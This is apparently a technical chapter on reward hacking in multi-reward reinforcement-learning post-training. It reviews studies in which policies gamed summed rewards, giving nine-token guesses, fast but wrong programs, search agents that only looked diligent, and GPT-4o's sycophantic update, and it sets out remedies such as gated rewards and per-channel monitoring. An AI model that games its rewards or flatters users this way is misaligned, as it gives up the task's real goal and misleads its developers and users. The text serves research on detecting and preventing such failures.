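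Other tricks fool one judge but not others. By the end of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, all three frontier models on their panel rejected most of the rubric criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar gap with a single judge of 1.7 billion parameters. Policies trained against that judge eventually earned very high rewards from it, while their scores from a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, declined.

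A stronger judge can catch errors that a weaker one misses, but the fusion rule determines how much its score affects the combined score. If a policy fools four weak judges into awarding 1 and a fifth, stronger judge awards 0, the mean is 0.8 and the median is 1. The minimum is 0, but it would also be 0 if the strong judge approved a good answer and one weak judge wrongly rejected it. If a developer knows which judge is more reliable, giving it more weight, or using it alone, may work better than any rule that treats all five alike.

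## How combining sound scores can defeat the main goal

Better judges make a score more accurate, but training can sacrifice the main goal even when every score measures what it should. This can happen when the rule for combining the scores gives full credit for a side goal that is much easier to reach.

Suppose a policy gets one point for solving a hard mathematics problem and one point for keeping the answer short. Reasoning at length only sometimes earns the correctness point, while a bare guess always earns the brevity point, so training makes guesses more common. Each group then contains fewer worked solutions. With fewer correct answers to reinforce, the policy becomes less and less likely to relearn how to solve the problems. Li, Woo and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking. Yuan, Fan and colleagues studied much the same failure under the name aggregation-induced reward hacking.

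### An easy option and a hard one

Li and colleagues reduce the problem to one prompt, two pass-or-fail channels and three options. One option does nothing and earns nothing. The easy option always passes the auxiliary channel and passes the primary channel with probability $\eta$. The hard option passes both channels with probability $\eta$. When it doesn't, it passes the primary channel alone with probability $\rho$ and otherwise fails both. They call $\eta$ the compatibility of the channels and $\rho$ the primary success rate. The table uses $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$.

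| | Easy option | Hard option |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both channels | 10% | 10% |
| Passes only the auxiliary channel | 90% | 0% |
| Passes only the primary channel | 0% | 81% |
| Passes neither | 0% | 9% |
| **Average sum of the scores** | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| **Average true reward** | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The true reward in the last row weights the primary channel at 0.9 and the auxiliary channel at 0.1. By that measure, the hard option is more than four times as good as the easy one. The easy option still scores 0.09 higher on the plain sum, because the hard option fails completely 9 percent of the time and the easy one never does.

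Li and colleagues calculated the average GRPO update for groups of eight and applied it repeatedly. At the start, the policy did nothing half the time, chose the hard option 45 percent of the time and chose the easy one 5 percent of the time. The hard option gained at first because both options beat doing nothing and the policy tried the hard one far more often. Once the policy had almost stopped doing nothing, the hard option's occasional failures made the updates favor the easy option, which reached 99 percent after about 10,000 updates. The true reward rose and then fell to 0.19.

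They also prove that the easy option wins from any starting policy, under these assumptions:

- The fusion rule treats the two channels alike. It never lowers the reward when a channel improves, and it pays more for passing one channel than for passing none.
- Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1.
- The policy follows its expected update exactly, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty.

The theorem describes where training ends, but training can take a very long time to get there. From one starting point with $\eta=0.8$ and $\rho=0.5$, the easy option took a million updates to reach 99 percent.

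The theorem does not cover the minimum, because the minimum gives no reward for passing only one channel. It does not cover MO-GRPO either, because MO-GRPO standardises each channel separately. In the example above, MO-GRPO reaches the easy option even sooner than GRPO, after about 7,200 updates. But if $\eta$ rises to 0.2, MO-GRPO stays with the hard option from the same starting point, while GRPO still abandons it.

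One could object that the policy has done nothing wrong here, since it maximised the sum it was given. If the true reward is $w_P$ for the primary channel plus $w_A$ for the auxiliary one, the hard option is better by

$$(1-\eta)(\rho\, w_P-w_A),$$

which is negative when the true weights are equal. A developer who valued correctness and brevity equally should therefore want the easy option. The theorem describes a developer who cares mainly about correctness but gives it no priority in the reward. That mistake is easy to make, because equal weights look neutral, and the sum doesn't reflect the fact that a short answer is worth little if it is wrong.

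### What happened with brevity and speed

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. One reward signal checked the final answer, and the other rewarded any response under 200 tokens. The table shows the larger model's results on held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens | Correct and short |
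|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian weights | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Every method except Trust-Anchored Gating, which makes credit for brevity depend on a correct answer, produced a policy that skipped the reasoning and wrote only a guess of about nine tokens. These policies also seem to have repeated their guesses from one attempt to the next. The policy trained on the equal sum was right 20.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, and three more attempts added little more than a percentage point. For the policy trained on correctness alone, extra attempts raised the success rate from 50.3 to 63.4 percent.

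The Lagrangian run shows that a policy can fail to recover even after the brevity reward is gone. The brevity weight started at 0.5 and fell whenever more than half the responses were short. Once the policy passed that target, the weight reached zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The policy still finished with nine-token guesses. By the time the weight reached zero, it had probably stopped producing worked solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce.

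A KL penalty did not help either. With a coefficient of 0.01, the policy trained on the equal sum collapsed as before. With a coefficient of 1, it hardly learned anything, and its accuracy stayed at about 5 percent.

However, this set-up was unusually harsh because responses could not exceed 512 tokens. The original model averaged 497, so the limit must have cut off most of its answers. Li and colleagues also gave a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, up to 4,096 tokens and counted anything under 512 as short. Under the equal sum, its responses shrank to nine tokens early in training, then recovered and kept swinging between long and short. The model ended at 57.9 percent accuracy, compared with 70.8 percent when trained on correctness alone and 66.3 percent with Trust-Anchored Gating.

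Some Llama policies avoided the collapse. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B trained on the equal sum learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 55 and 62 percent. Lagrangian weights kept accuracy above 60 percent, about the same as Trust-Anchored Gating at 62.7 percent. Training on correctness alone gave 76.6 percent, so every method that shortened the answers also reduced accuracy.

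The programming tests produced a similar failure without such a tight limit on length. The auxiliary channel rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 45.9 percent before training. It rose to 59.3 percent after training on correctness alone and to 59.5 percent with Trust-Anchored Gating, but fell to 35.0 percent with the equal sum. The policy trained on the sum had learned to write fast programs that gave wrong answers.

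In two further settings, the side goal conflicted with the main one by design. One rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5 percent of the problems had them. The other rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. When trained on the equal sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward, Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers almost every time and solved 2.6 percent of the mathematics problems in four attempts, compared with 48.1 percent when trained on correctness alone. These two side rewards imitate loopholes in a grader, so they are not sound scores. The brevity and speed tests are better evidence that combining sound scores can do damage.

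### Paying for the side goal only after the main one

Trust-Anchored Gating picks one channel as the anchor and pays for the others only when a response passes it. With $R_a$ the anchor's score and $\lambda_k$ the weight of auxiliary channel $k$, the reward is

$$f=R_a\,\frac{1+\sum_{k\ne a}\lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_{k\ne a}\lambda_k}.$$

With one auxiliary channel and $\lambda=1$, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns 0. In the two-option example, the easy option then earns 0.10 on average and the hard one earns 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that the hard option wins from any starting point and for any positive $\lambda$ if the anchor is the primary channel, $\eta$ is below 1 and $\rho$ is above 0.

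This guarantee assumes that both options have the same chance of passing both channels, which may not hold in real tasks. Suppose a terse style solves 30 percent of problems and always counts as short, while a full style solves 50 percent and never counts as short. With $\lambda=1$, the terse style earns 0.30 on average and the full style 0.25, so the gate favours the less accurate policy. With $\lambda=0.25$, a correct long answer earns 0.8, so the full style averages 0.40 and beats the terse style. The size of $\lambda$ can therefore matter, although in a test on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy varied only between 25.4 and 28.2 percent as $\lambda$ rose from 0.25 to 4, with no clear trend.

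The gate did encourage some gambling on short answers. After gated training on brevity, 37 percent of Qwen3-4B's responses were short and wrong, up from 8 percent after training on correctness alone. A wrong short answer earns no reward, but a short attempt might still succeed. The model's single-attempt accuracy fell from 50.3 to 43.8 percent. Developers must decide whether answers 44 percent shorter justify that loss.

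### Choosing the anchor

If the developer doesn't know which channel to trust, the method chooses by experiment. It trains a separate copy of the original model on each channel alone for 300 short steps, then measures how far each copy has moved:

$$\text{drift}_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|y|\big]}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the copy trained on channel $k$, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $|y|$ is the length of the copy's response. Dividing by length makes a nine-token answer comparable with a 300-token one. The channel with the least drift becomes the anchor. The method then discards the copies and starts joint training from the original model.

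An exploitable channel is expected to lead the policy to write strange text that the original model almost never writes. KL divergence measured on the policy's own responses is sensitive to this. If the policy uses a trick in 5 percent of its responses, and the original model would use it once in a million, the divergence is at least 0.49, and it grows as the trick becomes rarer in the original model. If the divergence is measured on the original model's responses instead, it can't exceed about 0.05, because those responses almost never contain the trick.

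The rule selected correctness in every setting Li and colleagues tried. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, drift was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. On programming, it was 0.69 for speed and 0.04 for correctness. Each trial run uses less than a tenth as many responses as the main run, so the extra computation is modest for two or three channels but would add up for a long rubric.

Low drift is weak evidence that a channel can be trusted. A format check that the original model already passes would produce little drift because training has almost nothing to change, so it could be selected even though it doesn't measure correctness. A channel that rewards flattery might also be selected, since flattery is ordinary text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true reward. In their tests the right answer was known in advance, and most developers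 who have a correctness check would choose it without running an experiment.

The gate also works poorly when two goals, such as helpfulness and safety, are equally important. With $\lambda=1$, an empty but safe refusal earns 0.5 if safety is the anchor, and a helpful but dangerous answer earns 0.5 if helpfulness is the anchor. The method assumes a single main goal, and its developers leave other cases to future work.

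### Weights that follow the lagging channel

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but change its weights during training. They first recorded a collapse when training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length score must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earned 2 points, while a correct answer that broke the format and length rules earned 1. Short, well-formatted wrong answers soon dominated the groups.

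Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, gives more weight to channels that score low, vary a lot or have stopped improving. For each channel $i$, it tracks a smoothed average $\mu_i$, the spread $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ the mean of the averages and $\text{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, the default settings give

$$U_i=\text{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\,\text{softplus}(-5\Delta_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j},$$

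apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, suppose that all three channels are pass or fail, accuracy averages 0.25, format and length each average 0.95, and none is changing. The weights come to about 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 for each of the others. A correct but untidy answer then earns ten times as much as a tidy wrong one.

The table gives scores averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the plain mean of the other three.

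| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, accuracy counted double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, while adaptive weights raised it by nearly 5. The adaptive policy is better only because accuracy matters most, since it follows the format and length rules much less often and has a lower mean score. On AIME, the hardest of the three benchmarks, only 43 percent of its responses had the correct format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, which may reach the 3,000-token limit before the policy closes the required tags.

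The harm from fixed weights varied with the model and the training method. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base started at 8.5 percent accuracy and reached 15.9 percent with fixed weights and 18.6 percent with adaptive ones. With fixed equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 52.5 percent accuracy under GDPO and 54.3 percent under Proximal Policy Optimization, compared with 37.5 percent under GRPO. Much of the damage in the main test therefore came from how GRPO handles the summed reward. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 percent under GDPO and 57.8 percent under Proximal Policy Optimization.

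Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in answers that must cite documents. On the ELI5 question set, fixed weights raised citation scores but lowered correctness, from 22.2 to 18.0 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 14.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On another set, ASQA, both correctness and citation improved. Adaptive weights gained less than a point when the rewards were reward-model scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Those scores rise and fall together, so pursuing the easy ones does little harm to the main goal.

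### Can a fixed weight be low enough?

A developer might prefer to keep fixed weights and make the side goals count for less. Doubling the weight on accuracy, as in the table above, was a weak test of this. With weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for tidiness and brevity, a tidy, short, wrong answer scores the same as a correct answer that is neither tidy nor short. Accuracy needs more than twice the weight of each side goal to outweigh both together.

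Li and colleagues tested lower weights, starting with their two-option model. The table shows how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before the policy abandons the hard option. These limits are for the case where no response can pass both channels.

| Hard option's success rate | Without dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO, starting mostly on the hard option | GRPO, starting mostly on the easy option |
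|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any fraction below 1 | any fraction below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none |

At a success rate of 0.2, a policy trained with GRPO abandons the hard option from either start, even when the auxiliary weight is a thousandth of the primary one. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the auxiliary weight in groups with no correct answer. Without the division, a small enough weight always prevents this in the model, but a prompt with a 1 percent success rate would need a weight below a hundredth. The training runs that left out the division all used equal weights, so combining a small weight with no division remains untested on language models.

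In the negative-answer setting, Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights only delayed the collapse, and accuracy ended at 2 or 3 percent, compared with 31 percent for training on correctness alone. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 61.6 percent to the end of the run, though the same weights failed in the brevity setting. The 4B policy that held up may not have trained long enough to collapse. Under equal weights in the negative-answer setting, the 30-billion-parameter model matched correctness-only training for most of its run and then fell to 4.4 percent.

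Adaptive weights are erased in the same way in groups where every answer is wrong, yet they worked for Yuan and colleagues, probably partly because their policy had a higher success rate. It was right 26 percent of the time at step 35. If all problems are equally hard, a policy with that success rate gets every answer wrong in about 9 percent of groups of eight. Qwen3-4B was right 5 percent of the time before the brevity runs, and at that rate the figure is 66 percent.

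The adaptive formula could even make things worse at first. In the brevity setting, the original Qwen3-4B gave correct answers 4.9 percent of the time and short answers 1.1 percent of the time. Because brevity lagged, the default formula would have given it more than twice the weight of correctness. The weights would shift back as short answers became common, but perhaps too late to save the worked solutions. Yuan and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a fixed preference that multiplies the adaptive weights throughout training. With a double preference for accuracy, their policy reached 60.2 percent, about the same as without it. Neither paper directly compares adaptive weights with a gate.

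### A search agent and a chat assistant

The controlled tests use pass-or-fail side goals chosen for the experiment. Verma (2026) describes a less artificial case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, the book that also records the failed GDPO attempts. A 4-billion-parameter agent answers questions with a search tool. Its reward was F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, plus credit for grounding the answer in retrieved text, minus penalties for searching too much, repeating searches and writing invalid tool calls.

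| Training step | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| 500 | About 26.8% of held-out answers match exactly |
| 1,000 | Training score about 0.50, grounding about 88%, exact matches down to about 19.9% |
| 1,302 | Collapse, with responses growing until they hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapse again, after a doubling of the length limit |

The second collapse suggests that the length limit was not the root cause. The agent had learned to look diligent because it could earn credit for grounded answers and economical searching without answering correctly. Verma's timing is inconsistent. In the main text, reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, with the reward still climbing, but in the timeline, accuracy was already down by step 1,000 and the training score had collapsed by step 1,302.

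The remedy was again a gate. With $F$ the F1 score and $B$ the total of the grounding credit and the penalties,

$$r=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,B.$$

The multiplier on $B$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this smooth curve to a strict pass-or-fail gate, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is mistaken, because GRPO never differentiates the reward. The curve is still useful because it gives partly correct answers some credit for good behaviour. But it also removes every penalty when the answer is completely wrong, so an agent that is going to fail loses no reward by searching twenty times.

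Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking and that an ungated version did worse. An agent trained on F1 alone also collapsed by about step 600 and made excessive tool calls. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, by contrast, correctness alone was the safe choice. The results probably differ because the search agent's F1 scores often tied within a group, leaving it nothing to learn from, and the other channels broke those ties. Side channels can therefore support the main goal as well as undermine it, which is a reason to gate them instead of dropping them.

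The account is useful as a detailed case, but its measurements are too rough to establish how much the gate helped. Verma chose early checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of around 16 points on a single dataset. Two later evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and the book does not resolve the discrepancy.

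Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

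The OpenAI case is closer to ordinary practice than a reward for nine-token guesses, because the new signal had an obvious purpose and each change had looked beneficial by itself. But it is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because OpenAI changed several things at once and presented its explanation as an early assessment. User ratings are also a flawed measure of quality, so the case combines a biased signal with a change in how the signals were balanced.

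### Curves that reveal the failure

The combined reward is the least useful curve for monitoring because it rises throughout this kind of failure. In the collapse that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a separate plot of accuracy would have shown the problem within five steps. The plots should show each reward before weighting, since a small or changing weight can hide a large change in the reward.

Separate averages don't show whether the same responses pass both channels, so Yuan and colleagues also tracked the share of responses that were wrong but passed the format and length checks. The share that passes every check can also mislead, so developers need to track all the combinations. In the brevity test on Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that were both correct and short was 11.8 percent under correctness-only training and 20.7 percent under the equal sum, even though pass@4 was 41 points lower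 under the equal sum. A developer who tracked only the share of correct and short answers would have chosen the equal-sum policy, which guessed.

Response length and the gain from extra attempts are additional signs that are easy to measure. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems it could rarely solve, the equal sum reduced its median response to 8 tokens. Its accuracy was 17.2 percent, not far below the 20.1 percent from correctness-only training, so it would have been hard to tell from the accuracy curve alone that the policy had stopped reasoning.

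For tasks with no answer key, the developer needs a separate test for the behaviour that the new reward signal might encourage. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and user trials looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Verma recommends logging whole episodes, including the searches, the retrieved documents and the reason for each failure, because an agent that searches well and one that answers from memory can have the same accuracy.

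Held-out accuracy can rise during training even when a side goal is holding it back, so detecting the loss requires a comparison run without the side goal. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 54.4 percent before training to 57.9 percent under the equal sum with brevity, but reached 70.8 percent when trained on correctness alone.
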